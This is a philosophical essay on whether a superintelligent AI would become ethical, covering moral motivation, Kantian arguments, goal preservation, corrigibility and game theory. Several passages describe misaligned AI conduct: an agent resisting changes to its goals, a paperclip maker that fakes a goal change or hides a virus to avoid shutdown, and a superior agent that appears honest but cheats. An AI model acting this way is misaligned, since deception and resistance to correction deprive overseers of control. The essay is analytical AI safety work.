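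One argument for Hume's view is that people with the same moral beliefs often have different motives, which would be surprising if the beliefs were enough to motivate them. Opponents reply that people who aren't motivated by their moral beliefs have failed to understand something. Some virtue theorists say that only people who fully understand their situation and how to live will reliably want to do what is right. This reply should appeal to anyone who thinks intelligence makes agents ethical, because intelligent agents presumably understand more, but understanding how to live takes much more than being able to predict what will happen.

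Even if moral beliefs always motivate, they may do so only weakly. The philosopher J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato the much stronger view that knowing the Good makes people pursue it, "overruling any contrary inclinations". Plato therefore thought philosopher-kings could be trusted with unchecked power. Mackie agreed that objective values would have to motivate this strongly, but concluded that there are none, because they would be unlike anything else in the universe. Most realists avoid his conclusion by denying that objective values must motivate so strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contemporary philosophers apparently all deny that moral motivation is ordinarily overriding.

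With a perfect forecast, the corrupt dam keeper earns 50 by staying silent before a flood and 16 by sounding the alarm. Suppose he comes to believe that silence is wrong, and the belief counts against silence as much as losing 20 would. Silence is still worth 30 to him, so he stays silent and the town floods. The belief would have to count for more than 34 to change his decision, and for even more if the building firm offered him a larger share. The forum post acknowledges in a footnote that other motives could outweigh the moral one.

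Moral knowledge does guide some people reliably. If someone who thinks she should keep a promise becomes convinced that she should break it to help a stranger in need, her motivation usually changes too. A follower of Hume can explain this by saying she has a standing desire to do whatever is right. An agent with a strong enough desire to do right would act on any moral truth it discovered. But such an agent already wants to be ethical, and its intelligence only helps it work out how.

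### Teaching a machine ethics

If intelligence doesn't make an agent want to be ethical, someone has to build that desire into it. Bostrom expected this to be extremely difficult. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he pointed out that programming languages have no built-in term for "happiness", so a programmer would have to define it using mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers.

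The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, replied that this argument would apply equally to computer vision, which Bostrom assumes AI researchers will solve. Davis considers understanding human ethics one of the easier problems in AI. A system would need that understanding to follow a story, and also to manipulate people as Bostrom fears, because anyone who seems completely amoral is at a great disadvantage in dealing with others. Once a machine understands human morality, Davis finds it hard to see why getting the machine to follow it would be difficult.

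Davis suggests that the designers choose a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the machine can't manipulate their opinions. The designers would have the machine read these people's biographies and instruct it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Davis offers this as a minimum standard that would stop the machine from enslaving or exterminating people, not as a theory of ethics.

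Davis argues persuasively that an intelligent agent could understand ethics. Language models learn to discuss moral questions from the same kind of text that teaches them everything else, and nobody has to define happiness in terms of memory registers first. But his example of manipulation also shows why understanding ethics isn't enough to make an agent ethical. A swindler studies what people consider honest in order to look honest. The swindler may predict perfectly what Davis's admirable people would disapprove of, and use those predictions to avoid getting caught.

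The instruction about the dead therefore works only if the machine has some goal that makes it obey, such as wanting to follow its instructions as its designers intended. Davis may be right that giving it this goal is easy, but the designers would still be supplying the goal, and the machine's intelligence would only help it interpret what they meant.

### Does consistency require respect for others?

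Followers of Immanuel Kant argue that an agent needs no separate desire to be ethical, because any agent with a consistent way of deciding what to do is already committed to respecting others. If they are right, thinking clearly about its own choices would be enough to make a machine ethical, whether or not it discovered moral facts in the world.

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, starts from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer by relying on some idea of who they are, such as a mother or a doctor. But they need these roles only because they are beings who can't act without reasons. Anyone who takes her roles seriously must therefore value her own humanity, by which Korsgaard means this need for reasons. And because reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, she must value humanity in everyone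 else too.

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth reached a similar conclusion from the needs of any agent:

1. An agent acts for some purpose that it considers good.
2. It can't achieve its purposes without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so it must regard these as necessary.
3. It must therefore claim a right to them.
4. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent, so it must grant the same right to every other agent.

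Gewirth called the result the principle of generic consistency. In his view, an agent that violates other agents' freedom or well-being contradicts itself. In *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), András Kornai applied the principle to artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim have likewise argued that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical. They argue that it would act for reasons, and that a reason that justifies an act for one agent justifies it for any agent in the same position.

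Petersen points out that if these philosophers are right, and an agent has to be coherent to be intelligent, then every superintelligence will be ethical. He calls this highly controversial because Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, countered Korsgaard with the example of a Caligula who is coherent yet aims to maximise suffering.

Gewirth's third step is the easiest for Caligula to reject. A chess player needs her queen, but she doesn't conclude that her opponent has a duty not to take it. She can also admit that her opponent needs his queen just as much and still capture it without contradicting herself. In the same way, Caligula can say "I need my freedom" without saying "You ought to respect my freedom". If he claims no right for himself, consistency doesn't require him to grant one to his victims.

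Hooker and Kim's demand that reasons apply to everyone doesn't obviously rule out Caligula's aim of maximising suffering either. An ordinary thief makes an exception for himself, because he wants to steal while other people respect property. But Caligula can sincerely want everyone to maximise suffering, even if some of it is his own.

Korsgaard would say that Caligula can't easily shut out his victims' reasons. She agrees with Mackie that Plato's kind of objective value doesn't exist, but she thinks the people and other animals we constantly meet can tell us what to do and make us do it. In her view, someone who hears "Stop, you're hurting me" hears a reason to stop, not just a noise. But Caligula understands the words and takes them as evidence that his plan is working. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even most philosophers sympathetic to Kant find this part of Korsgaard's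 view elusive.

A successful Kantian argument would show that intelligent agents respect one another's rights, not that they choose the best outcome for everyone affected. They would be ethical by the standard of the doctor who refuses to take Ada's medicine, and that doctor rejects the first premise.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

A realist could accept that Caligula is consistent and still call him irrational. Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, which seems to show that a goal can be irrational in itself. If his indifference is irrational, then perhaps destroying people to make paperclips is irrational too, and a fully rational superintelligence wouldn't want to do it.

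Parfit imagines a man who makes no factual mistakes but doesn't care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday. The man chooses a painful operation on Tuesday over a milder one on Wednesday. He correctly predicts that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he himself will feel the pain, and he knows that Tuesday is just a day in a conventional calendar. So if Parfit is right that this preference is irrational, better prediction won't correct it.

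In a 2009 paper, Street defended the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays by asking what his life would be like. One version of him, whom she calls Hortense, starts to care about the pain when Tuesday arrives. Hortense books Tuesday surgery without anaesthetic to save a little money, knowing that on the day she will be horrified and cancel. She might hire thugs to carry her to the hospital, but her Tuesday self will remember the plan and try to escape. Hortense therefore has to plot against someone who knows everything she knows, which she could avoid by paying for the anaesthetic.

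If Hortense does, ordinary planning has led her to behave like the rest of us without realizing that pain is bad. This works only because her Tuesday self can fight back. The people a paperclip maker harms can fight back too, but they will lose if it is powerful enough. Petersen thinks Hortense's plans are incoherent because she doesn't treat herself as one agent over time. The paperclip maker doesn't have this problem if it wants the same thing every day.

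Another of Street's characters, Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while feeling it. He notices the pain but remains calm, like a monk walking on hot coals, so his preference is no longer obviously irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that Street has changed the example, because pain that doesn't distress Indy may not be as bad as pain on other days. The post then has him choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, with a machine ensuring that he fully experiences the Tuesday suffering, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

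That reply restores the intuition that something is wrong with the man, and many people will share it. But even if they are right, Parfit's example concerns only a person's own pain. To get from there to benevolence, a realist must also show that ignoring other people's pain is as arbitrary as ignoring one's own pain on Tuesdays. Parfit thought the boundary between people matters less than we suppose, but many philosophers who find the Tuesday man irrational think a selfish person can be perfectly rational.

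### Would a moral superintelligence be kind to people?

A machine that discovered the true morality and always acted on it might still not treat people well. Davis worries that such a machine could agree with the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, who called Gulliver's countrymen "the most pernicious race of little odious vermin", and replace humanity with a worthier species. Davis writes that people would be entitled to resist that decision, however wise it was.

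*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, considers total utilitarianism, a widely held moral theory that aims for the greatest total well-being and gives no priority to any species. If AI systems could be conscious and could turn energy into happiness more efficiently than people can, the theory would favour giving the energy to the AI systems.

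Suppose there are 10,000 units of energy, and each unit produces 1 unit of well-being if a person uses it and 10 if an AI does.

| Share of energy going to AI systems | Total well-being |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 99,991 |
| All | 100,000 |

The middle row is a compromise that Hendrycks takes from a paper by Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman. It gives up almost no total well-being and leaves people a tiny part of the universe, but a strict utilitarian forced to choose would pick the last row. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that what matters to a total utilitarian is whether AI systems are conscious or have preferences, and that it matters little in itself whether those preferences resemble ours.

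Replies to Hendrycks in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion, object that he treats impartiality as false mainly because he dislikes its implications, which slave owners also disliked. Another reply adds that a machine with badly chosen goals wouldn't fill the universe with happiness, so even someone who would welcome happy successors to humanity has reason to be careful about its goals. A utilitarian might also want people to stay in control because AI systems may feel nothing, or may suffer.

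Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, which weights each individual's concern for others by how closely connected they are, so that parents may put their own children first. One of his critics says that the paper proposing it gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. The theory could also be dangerous if an AI system followed it, because the system's closest connections might be to copies of itself, which it would then put before humans.

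Moral rules don't guarantee people's safety either. A machine that never killed, lied or stole could still outbid farmers for land until people had nothing to eat. To prevent this, it would also need a rule about helping others, and that rule would have to specify how much help it owed. A strict rule against exposing anyone to serious harm without their consent seems to forbid having children, because every child will suffer some serious harm and no child agrees to be born. If everyone obeyed it, humanity would die out within a few generations.

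Many philosophers would take these results as evidence that the theories are wrong. But a realist can't assume that the true morality matches our views, since the argument relied on the machine being able to correct our mistakes. If the machine told us that morality required our extinction, we would struggle to tell whether it had discovered a truth, had made an error, or was saying so because it wanted our land.

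For this reason Davis thinks it unnecessary and very dangerous to let a machine look for a better morality than ours. He would feel safer with one that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700. But in 1700 several European states were taking part in the Atlantic slave trade, and a powerful machine that enforced the standards of that time might never have let anyone abolish the trade.

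## Would an intelligent agent revise its goals for the better?

A machine that enforced the morality of 1700 could improve by reconsidering its goals, as many people have since reconsidered theirs. But it would need a standard for comparing its current goals with new ones, and the obvious standard is the goals it already has.

### Why agents tend to keep their goals

An agent is more likely to achieve its current final goals if it keeps them, so it usually has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity". This reason doesn't apply to instrumental goals.

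Suppose someone offers the corrupt dam keeper, who has a perfect flood forecast, a pill that would make him loyal to the town. He expects to earn 26.2 a night if he refuses it, but only 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 if he takes it, because he would then sound the alarm only before floods. So he refuses. He knows he would be glad afterwards if he took it, because the town's expected loss would fall from 44 to 6, but he doesn't care about that loss when he makes the choice. For the same reason, the loyal keeper would refuse a pill that would make him corrupt. An agent that reasons this way will keep its goals whether they are good or bad.

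Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They concluded that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of rewriting itself and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judged each future by the goals it would have by then could give itself an easy goal. For example, a keeper who reasoned this way might take a pill that made him want only for the river to stay wet.

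Some real learning systems don't meet these conditions. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error which actions bring reward, doesn't predict how modifying itself would change its later behaviour. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, adds that no agent has a perfect model of the world, so any agent might change its utility function by accident. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes that limited knowledge doesn't lead to future misalignment, but that failing to choose the best option can make a self-modifying agent's goals diverge exponentially from the original ones. Such mistakes give us no reason to expect improvement, since they could also make good goals worse.

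Designers may also be able to prevent this resistance. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for converting any goal that places no value on its own preservation into one that leads an agent to accept updates. People could then correct the agent, but whether its goals improved would depend on the corrections they made.

Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent might change its own final goals on purpose. It might drop a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never matter. It might also have a final goal about its goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. People do something similar when they decide to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake even if they don't much like children now. An agent that wanted to become compassionate would have a good reason to revise its goals for the better, but only because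 it already valued compassion.

### Can an agent learn what it ultimately wants?

The keeper's choice was easy because he knew exactly what he wanted. Petersen thinks a superintelligence usually wouldn't, and that working out its final goal would lead it towards ethics:

1. Nobody can write out a complex final goal completely in advance, so the agent has to learn it.
2. The agent learns it by making its beliefs and aims cohere.
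3. A coherent agent must take its future selves' goals into account.
4. Software can copy itself, so there is no sharp line between an agent's future selves and its other descendants.
5. The same connection runs backwards, to the agent's designers and the people who influenced them.
6. The agent therefore tries to reconcile everyone's goals, which is what ethical reasoning consists of.

Even the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" is ambiguous. Petersen asks whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy that they would snap in use. He also asks whether something is still a paperclip if nobody could use it once the machine has turned all the paper and people into more paperclips. If paperclips have to be useful, the machine is much less dangerous.

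The second step faces an objection that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, it must be judging that goal by some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Either way, it seems nobody can learn a final goal.

Yet people do seem to revise their final goals for the better. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, and we think he is better for it. One could say he only learned how to get the happiness he had always wanted, but "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hard to separate from working out how to achieve it. Petersen concludes that an agent can learn a final goal by making a vague one more specific. The standard for doing so is coherence, which he considers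 substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, an agent whose goal both required and prohibited very small paperclips would have to resolve the contradiction.

This is a good account of how a vague goal becomes precise. But an agent needs aims to make coherent, and the aims it ends up with depend on the ones it started with. Petersen (2020) accepts this in *Machines learning values*. He says coherence could count as the agent's fixed final goal, but no agent could seek coherence without other aims, such as food or images of paperclips.

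Petersen illustrates the difficulty with the example of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. He imagines that Raiffa scored Harvard 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia 5, 6 and 9.

| Weights for research, comfort and culture | Harvard | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 19 | **20** |
| 5, 3, 2 | **67** | 61 |
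| 3, 3, 4 | 61 | **69** |

Each set of weights gives a consistent answer. Petersen thinks one balance may still be better for Raiffa than another, since people wouldn't agonise over such choices if every answer were equally good. That may be true of Raiffa, who already cared about all three things. But an agent that gave other people's welfare zero weight could choose just as consistently.

Bostrom's example of a learnable goal avoids Hume's dilemma because the final goal stays fixed. He imagines telling a machine to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The machine would gather evidence about who wrote the description and what it probably says. This would change the machine's beliefs about its goal but not the goal itself. If a dictator had written the description, better learning would make the machine serve the dictator more faithfully.

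### From future selves to other people

Petersen's third step uses the example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and so has to plot against his later self. Petersen argues that a coherent plan needs the cooperation of the agent's future selves. It is usually clear who a person's future selves are, but if a program makes a plan and then copies itself, there may be no fact about which copy made the plan. Bostrom suggests that it might be better to tell such agents apart by their final values, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies or memories.

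Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the machine's designers. The paperclip maker directs its successors towards its own goals, so it will see that its designers directed it towards theirs. It can guess why people want paperclips, and will therefore make useful ones. Even if its designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on the boss of an office supply store, she got her goals partly from other people. The machine finds no sharp line between her goals and theirs, so it tries to reconcile them all.

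The usual objection to moving from concern for oneself to concern for others is that sacrifices for others are not compensated. Someone who has a tooth filled today will benefit next year, but someone who pays for a stranger's filling gets nothing back. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick based a similar point on the distinction between one person and another, which he called "real and fundamental". Petersen replies that compensation depends on a clear fact about who the later person is, and that software shows there may be no such fact.

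This may be a good reply to an egoist, but the paperclip maker isn't one. It never valued its own welfare, so it has no self-concern to extend to others when the boundary between itself and them becomes unclear. It would melt down one of its own copies for wire as readily as anyone else's computer if that would produce more paperclips.

Bostrom's threads also make the step harder. A shared final goal holds a thread together, so if someone changed a copy's goal from paperclips to thumbtacks, the copy would belong to a different thread, however similar its code. Agents with different final goals therefore remain distinct even if the line between their bodies is blurred. Petersen answers that the threads aren't distinct either while agents are still working out their goals. But a student can be undecided between becoming a pianist and a violinist without being unsure whether to pursue her neighbours'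 ambitions.

The backward step in Petersen's argument, from an agent to its designers, is the weakest. An agent has reason to care what its successors want, because they will carry out its plans. Its designers' purposes matter to it only if its goal refers to those purposes, or if they are evidence about what its goal is. Evolution made sex rewarding because sex led to reproduction, and people who know this still use contraception. Petersen himself notes that people have found ways to get this reward without the behaviour it evolved to encourage.

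Petersen admits that his argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to specify in advance. If a programmer could define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing left to learn about its goal. He also accepts that several plausible claims are much less plausible together. Six independent claims that are each 82% likely have only about a 30% chance of all being true, which is roughly the probability he gives to superintelligences being ethical automatically.

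His later paper calls the comfort offered by this argument "pretty cold". It proposes that designers reward a machine for many simple signs of human happiness, such as smiles, laughter and people's own reports. The machine might then infer that one thing underlies most of them and pursue that. Whether this produced a benevolent machine would depend on the designers choosing the right signs and balancing them correctly.

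### Would reflection change an agent's mind?

The usual case for existential risk from AI has two premises: the orthogonality thesis, and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the first is about instrumental intelligence, while the second is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. If so, the two premises don't combine into a valid argument.

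Müller and Cannon then ask whether one kind of intelligence could make both premises true. They imagine a superhuman Go player that realises it could win by bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why a system that can think this far beyond the game could never realise that some things matter more than winning it. To rule this out, they say, someone would have to show that the system couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them, or wouldn't act on the revised goals. They reply that people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, which counts against all four.

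In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig likewise argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and itself might change its final goal. He leaves open whether its new goal would include respect for people.

Häggström grants that a superintelligence might sometimes reflect on its final goals, but thinks it would rarely revise them. Suppose a paperclip maker considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, and usually keeps the one it has. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such a clever machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal all along must have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier.

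Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a thought could be accessible to the Go player: the player could consider it, or would accept it. The player can consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them. But greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping promises is better is false when everything else is equal, so a clever Go player will reject it.

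That reading of "better" is too narrow, because the machine would surely know that people use the word differently. But Häggström has another answer that doesn't depend on that reading. The Go player could accept that killing everyone would reduce the world's happiness and still not care about happiness. A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum discussion that Müller and Cannon started, similarly objected that agents can consider any claim without being motivated by it.

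One of Müller and Cannon's own examples suggests that reflecting on a goal usually means asking whether it serves a more important one. They contrast a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess, which makes sense because the adult wants the child to have fun. Reflection doesn't create a new concern in either case.

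Häggström concedes that his answer to Lindenfors is partly circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal of making paperclips is possible. If there are moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent can discover and must then act on, no such goal would be stable. He doubts that such truths exist, but gives the possibility some probability.

Reflection might also leave different agents with different goals. A commenter in the forum discussion imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. Each might abandon some confused beliefs, but neither would have a reason to start preferring the other's country, because their loyalties came from history, not logic. The commenter accepts that some goals might not survive careful thought. But if both selfish and altruistic outlooks can survive it, more thought doesn't ensure that an agent will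 end up altruistic.

An agent may also reflect on its goals too late. Another commenter imagines a machine that destroys all life, spends 30 million years proving every possible theorem about Go, and only then considers whether Go matters.

### Changing goals to get a better deal

An agent can have a good reason to change its final goal even when it judges the change by that goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes how this could happen if other agents can at least partly see what the agent wants and treat it differently as a result.

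Suppose a machine could make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if its programmers left it alone, but there is a 90% chance that they will switch it off first because they fear its goal. Its expected output is therefore 100 tonnes. It could promise to look after the programmers, but they know that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, and lets them check the code. They leave it running, and it makes 500 tonnes.

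The machine now really cares about its programmers, so its intelligence has made it more benevolent. But this result depends on the programmers' power to shut it down. If the machine could reduce the chance of a shutdown to 40%, keeping its original goal would be worth 600 tonnes, so it wouldn't change its goal. It would do better still by only pretending to change, or by hiding a virus that later restored its old goal. Miller and colleagues therefore expect other agents to look for evidence of a real change that is hard to fake.

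Other changes that Miller and colleagues describe would make an agent more reliable, harsher or simply odd:

| New final goal | How it serves the old goal | Likely effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Keep promises | Others agree to deals | Partners can rely on the agent |
| Take revenge, even at a cost | Enemies are afraid to attack | Conflicts do more damage |
| Never accept less than $80 of a shared $100 | The other party settles for $20 | The other party loses out |
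| Never give in to blackmail | Blackmailers look elsewhere | The agent may let hostages die |
| Avoid green paperclips | Enemies make green ones to spite it | Enemies waste their effort |

The bargaining goal can also backfire. If two agents each refuse to take less than $80, they get nothing.

Even honesty isn't always worth adopting. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if unsure. If the machine can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. If everyone knows the machine can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements and always raids the fields. Suppose the machine loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided.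 The honest machine loses 50 on average, and the dishonest one loses 20.

A series of goal changes can also defeat the goal that motivated the first change. In another of their examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because peace will allow enough extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of all paperclips. The former paperclip maker approved each change by the goals it had at the time, yet it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by also committing to reject any later change that would be a loss by its original goal, though its allies might then have trusted it less.

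The direction of such changes depends on who has bargaining power. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that captures a paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The paperclip maker obeys, which is good for the ecosystems, but it would have agreed to destroy the ecosystems for the same heap.

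Miller and colleagues expect goals to change most where many equally advanced agents compete for scarce resources and any slight disadvantage is fatal. Each agent would have to give up a little more of its original goal to become a more attractive ally or a more frightening enemy, until nearly all the survivors wanted almost nothing except what helped them survive. But they expect an agent far more powerful than all the others to keep its original goal, because it would not need to win anyone's trust.

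## Do foresight and understanding of others lead to cooperation?

An agent can behave better without changing its goals. Most people who pay a shopkeeper honestly would do so even if they didn't care about him, because they want to shop there again. Perhaps a selfish agent that looks far enough ahead will always find that cooperating serves its own interests. Or perhaps an agent that gets good enough at predicting other minds will begin to care about them.

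### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two traders exchange sealed crates. Each can fill the crate or send it empty, and neither can look inside before the exchange.

| | Other trader fills the crate | Other trader sends it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the crate | 3 | 0 |
| Send it empty | 5 | 1 |

A selfish trader does better by sending an empty crate whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other sends a full crate and 1 instead of 0 if the other sends an empty one. So two selfish traders who meet only once get 1 each, though both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because Albert Tucker explained it with a story about prison sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had already persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind 100 times in a row in early 1950.

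Repetition matters because a trader who cheats this month can lose next month's trade. Suppose each trader sends a full crate every month until the other sends an empty one, and only empty crates after that. Let w be the weight a trader gives next month's payoff relative to this month's, so that the payoff two months from now has weight w², and so on. The four payoffs are T = 5 for cheating an honest partner, R = 3 when both are honest, P = 1 when both cheat, and S = 0 for being honest with a partner who cheats.

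1. Staying honest for good is worth R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).
2. Cheating now is worth T this month and P in every later month, or T + wP/(1 − w).
3. Honesty is at least as good if R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).
4. Multiplying by (1 − w) and rearranging gives w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a trader gains by cheating once. With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A trader with a weight of 0.9 expects 30 from honesty and 14 from cheating. One with a weight of 0.2 expects 3.75 from honesty and 5.25 from cheating, so cheats.

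This is a real argument for decent conduct in a selfish agent, but w combines a forecast, the chance that the two will trade again, with the agent's patience, which is a preference. An impatient trader could predict next year's losses exactly and not mind them, so w isn't a measure of foresight.

Better forecasts can also destroy cooperation. Suppose both traders know that month 100 will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by cheating then, so both will. But then honesty in month 99 can't earn any reward in month 100, so both will cheat in month 99 too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier month. Two traders with only a vague idea of when their dealings would end could have kept earning 3.

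Even patient traders who expect to keep trading indefinitely may not cooperate. If each expects only empty crates from the other, neither gains by filling one. They could also settle into an unfair pattern in which one trader cheats every second month. With a weight of 0.9, the other would put up with this, because an average of about 1.5 a month is better than the 1 a month that follows a breakdown. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that the standard theory of rational play rules out virtually no behaviour over any finite stretch of an endlessly repeated game. Patience therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't explain why agents choose it.

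### When one side is stronger

Now suppose the traders no longer suffer equally when trade breaks down. One can take most of what she wants by force, so she gets 2.8 a month after a breakdown instead of 1. Her threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.8), or about 0.91.

| Stronger trader's monthly payoff after a breakdown | Weight on the future she needs | Average months of trade that a perfectly patient trader would have to expect |
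|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 3 or more | No weight below 1 is enough | No finite number is enough |

If the stronger trader still gets 3 or more a month after cooperation ends, she loses nothing by ending it and gains 2 in the month she does, so looking further ahead gives her no reason to cooperate. The weaker trader's threshold stays at 0.5, or falls to about 0.42 if a breakdown leaves him with only 0.2 a month. An imbalance of power therefore makes the weaker party more reliable and the stronger one less so.

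The stronger trader might also start out weak and expect to become strong later. If both traders can foresee that she will have no use for cooperation from month 50, then month 49 is in effect their last. Neither may then have a reason to cooperate in month 49, which can remove the reason to cooperate in month 48, and so on back to the present.

### The Fool and the sensible knave

In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* in *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes has a character he calls the Fool make the case for cheating. The Fool admits that breaking an agreement is unjust, but asks whether it might sometimes be reasonable, especially when the prize, such as a crown, would let the winner stop worrying about other people's blame or power. In the traders' terms, such a prize would raise the payoff after a breakdown above 3.

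Hobbes replies that nobody can survive by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs allies. They will accept or keep a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive them only if they fail to see what he is like, and he can't count on that mistake. Deceiving them is therefore unreasonable even if he is lucky enough to get away with it. Seizing a crown is likewise unreasonable, because the attempt will probably fail and success would teach others to try it.

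This is good advice for most people, but it depends on the agent needing allies, which a powerful enough agent might not. It also depends on the agent being unable to predict other people's mistakes, so the advice gets weaker as the agent gets better at predicting them.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume describes a "sensible knave" who uses such predictions. The knave accepts that honesty is usually the best policy. He follows the rule in general but "takes advantage of all the exceptions".

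Suppose a trader values each month's gains at 0.9 times the previous month's, and can sometimes send an empty crate and blame bandits. A single deception gains him 2. If his partner finds out, he loses 2 in every later month, which is worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 18 to him now. He therefore gains on average by cheating when the chance of discovery is below 2/18, or about 11%. Suppose that chance is 5% in half the months, when there are bandits on the road, and 35% in the other half. A trader who can't tell these months apart faces an average risk of 20% and stays honest, but a better-informed trader cheats whenever there are bandits.

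Hume admits that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfies the knave. He says that honest people are too averse to treachery for any profit to outweigh it, and that they value peace of mind and a clear conscience. The knave has traded these for "worthless toys and gewgaws". But that loss matters only to someone who can enjoy a clear conscience. He adds that knaves often plan to cheat in moderation, then give in to a larger temptation and ruin themselves. A more intelligent knave with better self-control would avoid that.

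Hume also suggests that anyone who could choose their own dispositions would choose benevolence, because it feels pleasant and other people wish the benevolent well. This may well be true of humans. But an agent that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have no use for the pleasant feeling, and would want people's goodwill only while it needed their help.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to justify keeping agreements without relying on such feelings. He argued that a rational agent should choose a disposition as well as individual acts. Other people can partly see what someone is like, and they make agreements with people who seem likely to keep them. So a person disposed to keep fair agreements with others of the same kind will get opportunities that someone like Hume's knave won't.

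Suppose the two traders will meet only once, but each can judge the other's character first. An honest trader gets 3 from an honest partner. A dishonest trader gets 5 if the partner misjudges him and 1 if the partner sees through him. If the partner sees through dishonest traders with probability p and never mistakes an honest trader for a dishonest one, the dishonest trader's expected payoff is 5 − 4p. This is less than 3 when p is above one half, so honesty is then the better disposition even in a single meeting.

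Here, better prediction makes honesty more advantageous only when the agent's *partner* is the one predicting. Knaves do worse if everyone becomes more perceptive together. But if one agent becomes far more intelligent than the rest, it can read them while they struggle to read it, so p falls, and its best policy may be to appear honest and cheat when it matters. Letting others inspect its code, as Miller and colleagues' paperclip maker does, would help only if they could understand it.

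### Those who can offer or threaten nothing

Selfish agents have reason to keep promises, pay debts and avoid attacking one another if they have roughly equal power, expect to meet again and can usually detect cheating. This is probably partly why many strangers in a large city treat each other decently.

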